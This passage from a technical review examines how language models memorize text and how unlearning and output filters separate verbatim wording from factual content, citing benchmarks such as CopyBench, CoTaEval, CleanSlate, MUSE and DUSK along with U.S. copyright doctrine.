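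A model can often recite a numbered list or a standard template with hardly any memory of the particular text, because it can work out the rest from the beginning. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, therefore divided the passages that Pythia models recite into "guessed" and "recalled" ones. They trained a classifier to distinguish guessed, recalled and unmemorized text using only the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was at least 89 out of 100 for each category, compared with 64.7 for the worst category in an earlier four-category scheme.

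Attention patterns also depend on the text itself. Repetitive text produces visible diagonal lines in them, so the classifier may partly be detecting types of text rather than types of memory. Even so, before counting a recited passage as verbatim memorization, a tester should check whether a reference model can complete it too.

Some evidence suggests that recitation depends more on certain connections than on others. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) reports small subnetworks, with no more than 5% of the connections in GPT-Neo-125M, that largely reproduced the effects under study. Subnetworks that could start a recitation could also continue it, but others could only continue it. However, the passages came from Wikipedia, and the examples include formulaic biographies of athletes, many of which Dentan and colleagues might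 well class as guessed.

### What happens when an edit stops recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove recitation without targeting particular passages. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a single memorized passage tends to curve sharply in a few directions, because small changes to the weights disrupt its recitation. These directions differ between passages, so the loss averaged over many texts is fairly flat along them. The averaged loss stays curved along directions that matter for many texts.

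The edit keeps the directions with the most average curvature and deletes the rest. It breaks a weight matrix into components, each linking an input direction v_j to an output direction u_i with strength C_ij. The product λ_i μ_j approximates a component's average curvature, where μ_j measures how strongly typical inputs vary along v_j and λ_i does the same for the gradients along u_i. The edited matrix is

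$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \lambda_i \mu_j \;\geq\; 0.6 \sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j$$

where S takes the components with the highest curvature first and stops once it covers 60% of the total. Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, another open model with public training data.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
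|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of the test passages exactly. Afterwards, it recited 3.4% of those from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. It still answered most factual questions, so it lost the wording without losing the content.

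The size of the gap is misleading, however, because exact recitation is a demanding test. A model that has an independent 95% chance of getting each token right will complete a 50-token passage only about 8% of the time. Giving credit for near matches does not fully solve the problem. The model builds on its own output, so one wrong token can lead to a different continuation even if the model could have predicted most of the later tokens correctly. A fairer comparison would supply the correct earlier tokens at each step and measure the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

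Difficulty alone cannot explain the whole pattern, because the edit hardly affected logical reasoning. On one demanding benchmark, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The damage also does not divide neatly between wording and facts. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The damage to rare facts was much more like the damage to recited text. Psychologists tend to class exact names and figures as verbatim, which fits these results better than counting every fact as meaning. Still, the results look more like a continuum, from highly specific content to widely shared skills,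 than like two kinds of trace.

The curvature edit also affected passages that nobody had singled out. BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off, cut recitation of training passages to 6%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. Different memorized passages evidently depend on partly different weights. The theory of curvature may not be essential, though, because ranking components by size, without using any data, gave almost the same results as the curvature edit in this model.

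### Does wording fade first during further training?

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment similar to the forgetting test that fuzzy-trace theory suggests. They inserted passages about fictional subjects into the training data of OLMo models partway through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical wording or in a new paraphrase each time. They then continued ordinary pretraining.

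Three memory tests each measured the probability the model gave to a target phrase. For a passage about a government of Mars, the exact test used a sentence from the passage saying that Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership". The paraphrase test said that it "experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership". The third test required the model to combine information from several sentences.

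To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the improvement remained after t further steps:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here ℓ is the log probability of the target phrase. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when ℓ returns to its value from before the model saw the passage. R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, and the table gives the steepness of that line for the 7B model. Higher numbers mean faster forgetting.

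| Training text and stage of pretraining | Exact sentence | Paraphrase | Combined information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, early | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Identical, middle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical, late | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased, early | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Paraphrased, middle | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrased, late | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The models did not lose the benefit of the exact sentence faster than the benefit of the paraphrase. This counts against the prediction that wording fades first, but the result depends on the measurement scale, as it does in people. The exact sentences gained more log probability to begin with, so losing the same share of that gain means a larger absolute loss.

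The exact test is also a weak test of wording, because both sentences end in the same phrase and differ only in the lead-in. A model could lose the ability to recite the passage and still produce the phrase equally well after either lead-in.

The models usually forgot combined information more slowly, as we might expect if broader meaning lasts longer. But they had also learned it least well, and a straight line fitted those results less closely. At the two earlier stages, training on paraphrases slowed forgetting on all three tests, so the variety of the training text mattered more than whether the test used the original sentence.

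### Two memories for the current prompt

Memory for a prompt offers a cleaner way to look for separate traces of wording and meaning, because some models hold it in two physically separate forms. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, stores data about every token of the prompt in an attention cache, which grows with the prompt and can be searched when the model produces the next token. A recurrent layer keeps a single state of fixed size and updates it with each token, so information from different tokens blends together. Hybrid models have both an attention cache and a recurrent state.

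Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what a hybrid model's attention cache and recurrent state each contribute. They ran the model on some text, then reset one and kept the other. The model then processed a question normally. Their main results cover two Qwen3.5 and two Falcon-H1 models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

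When asked for an entry in a small dictionary, the models answered correctly 64–99% of the time with only the attention cache, and never with only the recurrent state. The pattern reversed when they were told to answer in a particular language. They followed that instruction 61–79% of the time with only the recurrent state, but 1–5% of the time with only the attention cache. Some could still name the language if asked, but replied in English.

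The researchers then gave the models the DRM word-list test, with 8 to 10 words per list. They asked whether the list included a missing theme word ("sleep" for a list with "bed", "rest" and "pillow"), an unrelated word, or a theme word that was on the list. With both forms of memory intact, the models never accepted a missing theme word. The table shows how often they said yes with only one form intact. The last two models are larger, and the researchers tested them less extensively.

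| Model | Memory kept | Missing theme word | Unrelated word | Theme word on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | Recurrent | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| | Attention | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen 9B | Recurrent | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| | Attention | 1% | 0% | 86% |
| Falcon 3B | Recurrent | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| | Attention | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| Falcon 7B | Recurrent | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| | Attention | 60% | 56% | 100% |
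| Qwen 27B | Recurrent | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| | Attention | 29% | 20% | 100% |
| Falcon 34B | Recurrent | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| | Attention | 32% | 11% | 86% |

In the first three models, the recurrent state behaves much like gist in fuzzy-trace theory. The models accept a word that fits the theme and reject one that does not. Some information about particular words remains, though, since Falcon 3B accepted the theme word 72% of the time when it was on the list and 45% when it was not.

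Results from the other three models weaken the evidence for this division. With only its attention cache, Falcon 7B answered yes to more than half of the unrelated words. Qwen 27B answered yes to absent theme words equally often with either form of memory, and with only the recurrent state it missed about half of the theme words that were present.

A second test suggests that the recurrent state preserves more than meaning. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", the model was asked whether "sunlight" had appeared. With only the recurrent state, Qwen 4B wrongly answered yes for 32% of such words. When only one of the two parts had appeared, the rate was 18% or 5%, depending on which part. The effect went in the same direction in the other three main models. Global matching models of human memory explain this more easily than gist does.

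Resetting half of a model's memory also puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the errors may come from the disruption. To deal with this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. The dictionary entry in the answers came from the first text and the language from the second at least 99% of the time in three of the main models, and 87–89% of the time in Falcon 7B. Disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the dictionary and language results, but the word-list results still depend on the reset.

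None of the tasks tested whether a model with only its attention cache could summarise the text or identify the topic of a list. The cache may well support that too, in which case it would hold both wording and meaning.

### Word lists in ordinary models

Ordinary models usually avoid these false memories. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six models 12 word lists at the start of a conversation, then asked whether individual words had appeared. The largest Llama model rejected 98.9% of the theme words missing from the lists, and the largest Gemma and Qwen models rejected them all. People given the same lists reject only about 30%. Among the smaller models, Gemma 9B rejected 79.8% of the theme words and Llama 8B rejected 93.2%, while both rejected every unrelated word. Qwen 7B did badly on both kinds of word, which suggests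 a general tendency to say yes.

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports a slightly different result. GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of missing theme words and 5.3% of other new words, while two smaller open models accepted no theme words at all. The models studied only eight lists, so GPT-4.1's difference is based on few distinct theme words.

These tests resemble asking a person about a list that is still in front of them. The words remain in the prompt and the model can look them up through its attention cache, so accurate answers do not show whether it also has something like a gist trace. The hybrid experiment is more informative because it prevents this lookup.

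Ordinary models do make related mistakes when a prompt contains many items. In another test from the same GPT-4.1 study, the model read 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, then judged whether given pairs had appeared. When each item belonged to only one pair, the model wrongly accepted 16.9% of new combinations. When each belonged to 20 pairs, it wrongly accepted 52.5% but still recognised nearly all of the real pairs. Shared meaning cannot explain these errors because the names were invented. The model recognised the individual names but confused which ones had been paired.

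### How far the analogy holds

The hybrid models come closest to keeping separate traces of wording and meaning, but these traces are in a model's memory of the prompt, and unlearning edits only the weights. A model whose weights retained nothing of a document could still quote it perfectly if someone pasted it into the prompt. A word-list test that puts the list in the prompt therefore cannot show whether unlearning has worked.

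For knowledge in the weights, the analogy is useful mainly as a guide to testing. A model can lose the ability to recite a text but still use its content, so researchers need to measure both. But recitation depends on general language ability, recall of rare facts declines along with it, and there is no good evidence that models lose wording before meaning. None of these experiments produced an edit that removed a fact but left the model able to recite the sentence that states it.

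## What remains when only the wording is suppressed

Unlearning may have failed if a model loses the wording of a text but keeps its content. For some requests, though, removing only the wording is the goal, and copyright is the main example. A newspaper may object when a chatbot reprints its articles, but it does not own the events they report.

### What copyright covers

In the United States, copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts or ideas. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of facts that nobody can copyright.

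Rewording a text does not always avoid infringement, however. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1930 ruling, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, in which the court warned that if copyright covered only the literal text, a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. The court added that "patterns of increasing generality" fit any work as one leaves out more of the incident. These patterns resemble the levels of gist in fuzzy-trace theory. Copyright may protect a detailed plot with its characters, but not a general theme.

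The distinction has come up in litigation over ChatGPT. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss claims about ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels (IPWatchdog, *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, 2025). According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he held that a detailed summary could be substantially similar to a novel because it repeated the plot, characters and themes. Summaries of news articles in a related case had repeated only elements that copyright does not protect. The ruling did not decide whether the summaries of Martin's novels infringed copyright. As of November 2026, Stein had not yet decided whether training on copyrighted works is fair use (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

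### Blocking exact matches

The simplest way to stop recitation is to filter the model's output without changing the model. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, has an option to block suggestions that match public code over about 150 characters. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a stricter filter, MemFree. Whenever the model's next token would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list, MemFree makes the model use a different token. In the paper's experiments, the list held sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data.

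The filter blocks every listed sequence, but models still produced near-copies by changing a capital letter or some spacing, or replacing "and" with "&", and then continuing the memorized text. Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. It blocked a famous function from the video game *Quake* when the prompt used the original variable names, but after the researchers translated the names into French, Copilot wrote out the function with the translated names.

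Exact-match scoring has the same limit as exact-match blocking. Ippolito and colleagues also used overlapping word sequences to count near-copies from models with no filter. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorized passages as an exact-match count did, though they caution that their threshold could count too many passages or too few. A score of zero exact matches does not show that a model has lost the wording, let alone the content. A recitation with one misspelled word is poor evidence of gist retention, because the model can evidently still produce nearly all of the original text. A test of wording therefore has to count near matches.

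### Copying a plot without copying its sentences

CopyBench separately measures literal copying, non-literal copying and recall of facts. For literal copying, the model reads 200 words of a novel and continues it, and the score is the share of continuations that nearly match the next 50 words. For non-literal copying, the model reads the beginning of a story based on an event in a novel and must write an original story. Other models then check the story against about 20 key events from a study guide, and a program looks for character names that were not in the prompt. A story counts as copying if it shares more than five events or more than three characters with the novel. For recall, the model answers short factual questions about the books, and the score, from 0 to 100, measures how much its answers overlap in wording with the right ones.

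The table shows the 2024 results for Llama3-70B, which copied more than any other model tested.

| Version of the model | Literal copying | Shared events | Shared characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| With an instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| With MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

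MemFree nearly eliminated literal copying and left the other measures unchanged. The unchanged fact recall is unsurprising, since the correct answers averaged 2.6 words and a filter that looks for long matches would rarely affect them. The instruction-tuned version did less copying of every kind but also recalled fewer facts. Literal and non-literal copying do not always fall together. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, while non-literal copying, measured by shared events, rose from 1.5% to 3.4%.

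The event scores are less reliable than the others. When people checked a sample, only 68% of the events the automatic checker found were in the stories. There was also no reference model, and a model that had never seen a novel might still guess some of its events from the opening it was given.

### Training a model to favour paraphrases

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. In later work, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, instead trained models to make memorized passages less likely than paraphrases of them. They gave each model the openings of a million web documents, kept the 16,000 passages it continued most accurately, and had a larger model paraphrase them. Training then minimises

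$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p)}{\pi_0(p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_0(w)}\right)$$

where w is the memorized passage, p is its paraphrase, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other symbols are those of the NPO loss, with π_0 standing for the model before this training. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original. Unlike NPO, ParaPO pairs the text to be avoided with one that means the same, so the contrast is mostly one of wording.

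In Llama3.1-8B, ParaPO cut the recitation rate for book passages from 15.6% to 1.6%, although the training passages came from the web. Training on random web passages instead of memorized ones reduced it only to 12.6%. Using NPO on the books themselves reduced the rate to zero but hardly changed how much existing text the model reproduced in creative writing.

ParaPO also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 64.0% to 61.2%, and the model almost lost the ability to quote well-known poems and the openings of classic books (26.5% to 1.5%). Chen and colleagues did not question the model about the content of the passages it had been trained not to reproduce verbatim, so it is plausible but unproven that the model kept their gist. They note that the method does not directly target the copying of events and characters.

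A variant of ParaPO shows that wording can remain in a model after training suppresses it. Half of the training pairs carried the instruction "Copying: No", and the other half carried "Copying: Yes" with the preference reversed. The training also included ordinary preference data to protect the model's general abilities. The resulting version of Tulu3-8B correctly produced 27.5% of the quotations when the prompt allowed copying and 10.5% when it did not, compared with 28.0% before training.

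### Editing output vectors

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, target individual passages by changing a few of the model's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector v_i to the model's running computation, multiplied by an activation a_i that depends on the text so far. Switching a neuron off would remove everything it contributes. The edit changes only its output vector, by

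$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_z \left\| W_U^{\top} z - \delta_i e_t \right\|^2$$

Here W_U converts a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, δ_i is the desired change in the score of the next memorized token t, and e_t is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The edit therefore lowers one token's score while changing the other scores as little as possible. The main version of the method picks the places in a passage where the edit should work best, and makes at most five edits.

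In a test of 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite before editing, the edited model still reproduced 14.5% when it always chose the most likely token, and 24.5% when it had 21 attempts using several ways of choosing tokens. Allowing 20 changes per passage cut the 24.5% to 2.1%.

Editing one passage changed scores on general tasks by less than 0.4 percentage points. But it disrupted 19% of the model's correct predictions of the targeted tokens in other contexts, or 53% with 20 changes. An edit that stops a model from completing a sentence with "Richard" might therefore affect true statements about other Richards. The damage also accumulated across edits, with accuracy on a factual question-answering test falling by 1.3 points after 50 passages and 15.3 after 100. Hakimi and colleagues do not claim to remove the underlying information, and their recovery test would miss a paraphrase of it.

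### Unlearning the articles and losing the facts

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced CoTaEval in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. This benchmark tests whether a method can stop a model from copying a text without losing the facts in it. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on news articles, then tried to stop the model from reproducing some of those articles. The copying score below is the chance that a method copies less than another method picked at random, averaged over eight measures of similarity, so higher is better. The fact scores use word overlap, as in CopyBench.

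| Method | Copying score | Facts from blocked articles | Facts from other articles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3% |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3% |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9% |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8% |
| KL minimization | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6% |
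| Preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1% |

The last four rows are unlearning methods. Gradient difference and KL minimization add terms meant to protect the model's other abilities to gradient ascent, while preference optimization trains the model to favour other responses. Three of the four reduced copying more than any other approach, but all four lowered the fact score for the blocked articles by between 30% and 58%.

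Scores for articles that nobody had asked to block fell just as far, so the methods did not necessarily erase the blocked articles' facts in particular. Two of the methods also pushed accuracy on MMLU's four-option questions well below the 25% that guessing would give, so those models had probably lost much of their general ability to answer questions.

Methods that do not change the model's weights can also lose facts. R-CAD looks up a blocked article related to the prompt and lowers the probability of the tokens that the article makes more likely. When the search found the article that contained the answer, the fact score was only 5.7, because the article had made the right answer more likely as well as its own wording.

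### Choosing the forget set

CoTaEval supplies the articles to unlearn, but a songwriter's request would name only a song. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to turn such a request into a forget set. They found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Its lyrics also turned up in a computer program and a restaurant review. Some words in a recent song by The Weeknd were in training data that predates the song, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

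The CleanSlate benchmark covers 4,616 songs and 50 books. It measures how many passages a model can recite and, separately, how well it answers questions about the content, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. For each model, the researchers targeted 50 works for suppression. They built the forget sets either from related or matching text found in the training data or from the test passages themselves, which a developer could not normally use.

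Unlearning the searched forget sets with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, cut recitation of the requested works by only about 21% on average across six models. Unlearning the test passages themselves cut it by 99.4%, but also cut recitation of other works by 86.3%, accuracy on content questions by 6.5 points and general ability by 5.5 points.

The unlearning method mattered as much as the forget set. The next table averages results across three of the models and includes UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the unwanted tokens. Jha and colleagues built the searched set by searching pretraining data for keywords.

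| Forget set and method | Cut in reciting requested works | Cut in reciting other works | Content questions, points | General ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Searched, UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Searched, RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −2.3 | −12.7 |
| Test passages, SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| Test passages, UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | −2.6 | +0.1 |
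| Test passages, RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.2 | −5.9 |

UNDIAL comes closest to suppressing the wording while keeping the content. Its advantage is clearest in Qwen3-8B. Given the test passages, SimNPO and UNDIAL both stopped all recitation of the requested works, so they would get the same recitation score. But accuracy on content questions fell by 21.9 points with SimNPO and 5.2 with UNDIAL.

No combination was selective, however, since every method that strongly suppressed the requested songs and books also suppressed others. The benchmark's threshold may explain part of this. A passage counts as recitable if the model gives its next 100 characters a probability of at least 0.001. If those characters make up 25 tokens and each becomes 10% less likely, the probability of the whole sequence falls by about 93%, enough to take a passage from 0.01 to below the threshold. Small changes throughout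 a model could therefore look like a large loss of other works.

### When retained gist is a success

CleanSlate gives credit when a model retains knowledge of the cupboard under the stairs, whereas a correct answer counts against the method in a test of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge of virology. Experts at a 2025 meeting, summarised in *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), recommended choosing the test to fit the purpose, such as checking for exact recitation in some copyright requests. The ruling on Martin's novels suggests that exact recitation is too narrow a test for fiction, where a detailed retelling may also infringe.

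The purpose of unlearning also determines whether suppression is enough. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable creates confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. A filter may satisfy a publisher who objects only to a chatbot's output, but not one who objects to the training itself.

A score therefore means little until the developer has stated the aim. With the test passages, UNDIAL stopped all recitation of the requested works and lowered the score on questions about their content by 2.6 points. These results are close to ideal for a songwriter's request, but if the aim had been to remove the content, they would show that the method had almost completely failed.

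## What remains when unlearning targets the knowledge itself

Unlearning private facts or hazardous skills has to stop a model from using the content in any wording. Testing this requires at least two scores, one for wording and one for knowledge, and preferably a reference model.

### Separate scores for wording and knowledge

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates eight unlearning methods on both wording and knowledge, using the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles from after August 2023. The wording score compares a model's continuation of a passage with the real one. The knowledge score compares its answers with the correct answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text. Both use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

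Most of the methods lowered both scores to some degree. NPO and task vectors were especially effective but also sharply reduced the model's performance on material it should have kept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original weights.

The two scores overlap more than their names suggest. One sample knowledge question is about what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is a line of dialogue from the book, "There's more in the frying pan." A model that had lost only the wording could get this question wrong.

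DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), more cleanly separates what a model should forget from what it should keep, and it includes a retrained reference model. Its five documents describe 120 invented professors. Sixty appear in every document, in a different style each time, such as an interview or a list. Each document also covers 12 professors who appear nowhere else. After unlearning one document, a model should no longer reproduce its sentences or know the 12 professors found only there, but it should still know the 60 shared ones.

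Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then applied nine unlearning methods. The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100. "Retain training" adds ordinary training on the other documents, and "retain matching" keeps the model's predictions on them close to the original ones. The last method combines gradient ascent with a task vector.

| Model | Wording of the forgotten document | Facts found only there | Facts shared with other documents |
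|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Reference model | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 |
| Gradient ascent, retain matching | 27.1 | 24.9 | 56.2 |
| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| NPO, retain training | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 |
| NPO, retain matching | 29.7 | 30.4 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 |
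| Task vector | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 |

Seven of the nine methods lowered the wording score below the reference model's, but all nine left far more knowledge than the reference model has. Plain NPO and RMU stayed above the reference on both measures. NPO covered 82% of the distance to the reference on wording and 52% on facts, and RMU covered 68% and 37%. The facts remained even though the forgotten document described each of its 12 professors in all five styles, so the methods were applied to several wordings of each fact.

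This is good evidence that a model can lose a document's wording but keep usable facts from it, although the loss was not very selective. Task arithmetic cut the scores on facts found only in the forgotten document and on shared facts by about two thirds each. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once its score on facts found only in the other documents fell below 70, so the table compares the methods after they had done a certain amount of damage. Longer unlearning might have removed more of the target facts, along with more of everything else.

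DUSK tests for surviving knowledge with questions about facts such as a professor's birth year, office number or email address, which can be answered in a word or two. Psychologists would class many of these facts as verbatim details. DUSK shows that models can still supply them when questioned, but it does not test whether the models keep a general impression of a professor.

### Testing on text derived from the forget set

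A question-and-answer test covers only the questions it includes. Jia and colleagues instead looked for other text that should be affected if a model had really lost its knowledge of a book. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to remove one novel, "Book X", published after the model's original training data ended. The other 11 novels were the retain set.

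Jia and colleagues scored the fan fiction with Min-K%, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities of its least likely tokens. Even these tokens should be fairly probable if the model was trained on the text. The further a sentence's activations were from those of its 100 nearest sentences in Book X, the more the sentence looked like text the model had retained. They took this as a sign that the metric is unreliable, since the fan fiction builds on the novel.

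However, the fan fiction was in the fine-tuning data but not in the forget set. A model retrained without Book X would also have been trained on it, so a Min-K% result indicating that the model remembers it would be correct. The experiment shows that the effect of unlearning weakens with distance from the forget set, but not that the remaining knowledge came from the novel.

The main experiment uses newly generated sentences, which Jia and colleagues call surrogates. They make them as follows:

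1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set before any unlearning.
2. Have the original model continue a sentence from the forget set.
3. Search for changes that move the result away from the forget set in the model's activations, and then rephrase it. The rephrasing draws on the predictions of both models but gives more weight to the fine-tuned copy.
4. Repeat the previous step several times and keep the final sentence only if it passes three filters.

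For a sentence x, the filters are

$$p_f(x) - p_0(x) > \tau_1, \qquad p_0(x) > \tau_2, \qquad d(x) > 1.5\,\bar{d}$$

where p_0 and p_f are the probabilities from the original model and the fine-tuned copy, d(x) is the average distance from x to its 100 nearest sentences in the forget set, and d̄ is the average of the same distance for the forget set's own sentences. The first filter checks that training on the forget set makes the sentence more probable, which suggests that a model could learn something about it there. The second checks for fluency, and the third for distance from the original text. Jia and colleagues set τ₁ and τ₂ so that a quarter of the forget set's own sentences would fall below each.

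They tested three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU), which makes 18 settings. The forget sets were Book X, a collection of toxic comments and the biology texts used with WMDP. In each setting they applied seven metrics to both the forget set and 100 surrogates:

- the probability of the text
- three tests of whether it was in the training data, including Min-K%
- how much of it an optimised prompt could make the model reproduce
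- its probability according to an earlier layer
- its probability after partly reversing the unlearning

A metric counted as inconsistent if its average for the surrogates differed from its average for the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of the 126 comparisons, or 61.1%. The surrogates looked less thoroughly unlearned in 68 of these and more thoroughly in nine. Eight of the nine came from a single metric, which adjusts a text's probability for how easily the text can be compressed. Inconsistencies were most common for the novel, Book X, where they appeared in 38 of 42 comparisons, compared with 22 for biology and 17 for the toxic comments.

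The surrogates' higher scores are harder to interpret because there was no reference model. Jia and colleagues reasonably describe retraining a large model as too expensive, but they had added Book X themselves by fine-tuning, and it made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data. They could have fine-tuned another copy of Llama-3-8B without the book and measured how probable the surrogates were under that model.

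Such a model might well give many of them high scores. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel probably raises the probability of fantasy prose in general, so a sentence could pass the first filter because of its style, which a model would also learn from the other 11 novels. The second filter selects for sentences that were already probable under the original model. A language model also tends to predict its own sentences better than a novelist's.

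Jia and colleagues found that 90% of the surrogates fell into topic clusters dominated by sentences from Book X, even though the other novels contained far more text, so many surrogates probably contain something specific to the book. But the 61.1% figure measures how often a metric's result does not hold for related text, not how often unlearning leaves the book's content behind.

### Facts learned in several wordings

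According to fuzzy-trace theory, memory for gist is more durable than memory for exact wording. If the same is true of models, a fact learned in several wordings should be harder to remove than one learned in a single wording, because the variety gives the model a firmer grasp of the content.

The results from Wu and colleagues do not fit this prediction well. Llama2-7B completed unseen paraphrases much better after training on three descriptions of each fact than on one. Its score for the trained sentences fell from 0.95 to 0.92, so it had more usable knowledge but no better memory for the wording. The researchers then used gradient ascent and task vectors to remove some of the facts from these and similar models. Facts learned in several wordings were usually easier to unlearn.

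"Easier" here means that as unlearning gets stronger, the model loses the target facts faster than the ones it should keep, though it loses some of both. To measure this, Wu and colleagues plotted the score for retained facts against the score for target facts and took the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if both scores fall at the same rate relative to where they started, and larger if the target score falls faster. On unseen paraphrases, training on several wordings gave an equal or larger area in 44 of 48 comparisons.

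Half of those comparisons use an absolute version of the area, which favours the model that knew more to begin with. In one pair of Llama2-7B runs, the area relative to the starting scores was 0.62 whether training used one description or several, while the absolute area was 0.53 for one and 0.57 for several. Training on several descriptions did worse only on the relative measure, and even there it did at least as well about four times out of five. The improvements on that measure were mostly modest, such as from 0.52 to 0.60 for Gemma2-2B when gradient ascent used the original training sentences.

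The relative area also measures how selective the removal is, not how much unlearning it takes. The retained facts had several wordings too, so if extra wordings made every fact twice as resistant, removal would take twice as much unlearning but the relative area would stay the same. The results therefore leave open whether a firmly learned fact needs more unlearning, but they count against the idea that firm knowledge of a fact prevents a developer from removing it selectively.

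One possible explanation is that a model trained on several wordings of a fact links them, so that training against one also affects the others. The links that let the model use the fact in a new sentence would then also help spread the unlearning.

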